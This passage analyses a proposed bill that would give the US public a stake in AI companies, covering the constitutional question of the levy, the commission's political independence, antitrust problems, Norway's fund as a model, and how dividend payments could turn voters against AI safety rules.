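Calling the stock transfer a tax raises a constitutional problem. Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states according to population, which would be unworkable here because most AI companies are in a few states. This rule doesn't apply to an excise, which is a tax on an activity, so Sanders's bill describes the levy as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". But the amount owed has little to do with activity, since a company with $201 million in yearly AI sales would owe half its stock, as would one with $200 billion. A court could therefore conclude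 that the levy is a tax on ownership rather than an excise. A tax on profits would avoid this uncertainty because the Sixteenth Amendment plainly allows it.

### Political control

DeHaven objects that the federal government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. The American Action Forum fears that firms would compete for favour in Washington instead of for customers, and that an AI company with government directors could lobby through them for rules that keep out new competitors.

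The bill includes rules meant to limit political influence on the commission. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, none could own shares in an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Courts might not uphold the limit on removal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though that agency had a single head rather than a commission.

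The appointments are a more serious weakness. The president would choose the commissioners from lists that the press release calls bipartisan. Under the text, the Senate majority leader writes four of the lists and the speaker of the House writes three. They must consult senior members of the other party on five of the lists, but the minority leaders write none. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, it would write every list and make every choice, and it could fill the three remaining seats with sympathetic independents.

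Putting government directors on the board of every large AI company would also create a problem for competition. The American Action Forum notes that the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate rivals, but its representatives would all pursue the same five goals, so it would be hard to tell agreement from coordination. The think tank goes too far when it says that common ownership is generally illegal, since large index funds lawfully own shares in most of the big technology companies.

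Norway reduces these risks by having its oil fund invest only abroad and own no more than 10 percent of the votes in any company. An American AI fund could take non-voting shares, which would pay the same dividends but give it no say over the companies. That would remove most of the objections above, but also the commission's power to block dangerous decisions. That power is a main purpose of Sanders's proposal, though people who mainly want to reduce inequality have less reason to insist on it.

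### Paying the public to stop objecting

Diamant (2026) reports in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* that nearly seven in ten Americans support requiring AI firms to make a transfer. This question measures approval of the principle better than support for a particular bill. People could favour a compulsory transfer and still dislike a 50 percent stake, government directors or losses in their own pension funds, many of which hold shares in the companies the bill would tax.

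Companies and politicians have noticed that a payment might make AI more popular. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that Trump defended his interest in a government stake partly by saying that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. A government that owns part of a struggling company has a reason to rescue it. Sanders's bill forbids spending the fund's money on a bailout, but it would not stop Congress from using other money.

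The payments would also give voters a reason to resist safety rules. If a new rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent, each person's payment would fall by about $100 a year, or about $400 for a family of four. People would notice that loss but not the rule's benefit, which might be preventing an accident. Alaska shows how strongly people can feel about such a payment. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore larger dividends, and the state's politicians have argued over the amount ever since.

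Sanders would reply that his plan gives the public votes as well as money, so the commission could impose safety measures from inside the companies. That answers the objection only as long as the commission is willing to reduce the payments. A 5 percent stake without votes would give the public no such power, but $7 a year from OpenAI would also give people little reason to keep quiet about safety. The conflict is greatest when a plan makes large payments and leaves the decisions to the companies. Congress could weaken this conflict by fixing the yearly payment in advance, or by averaging it over many years, so that no single rule had a visible effect on anyone's cheque.
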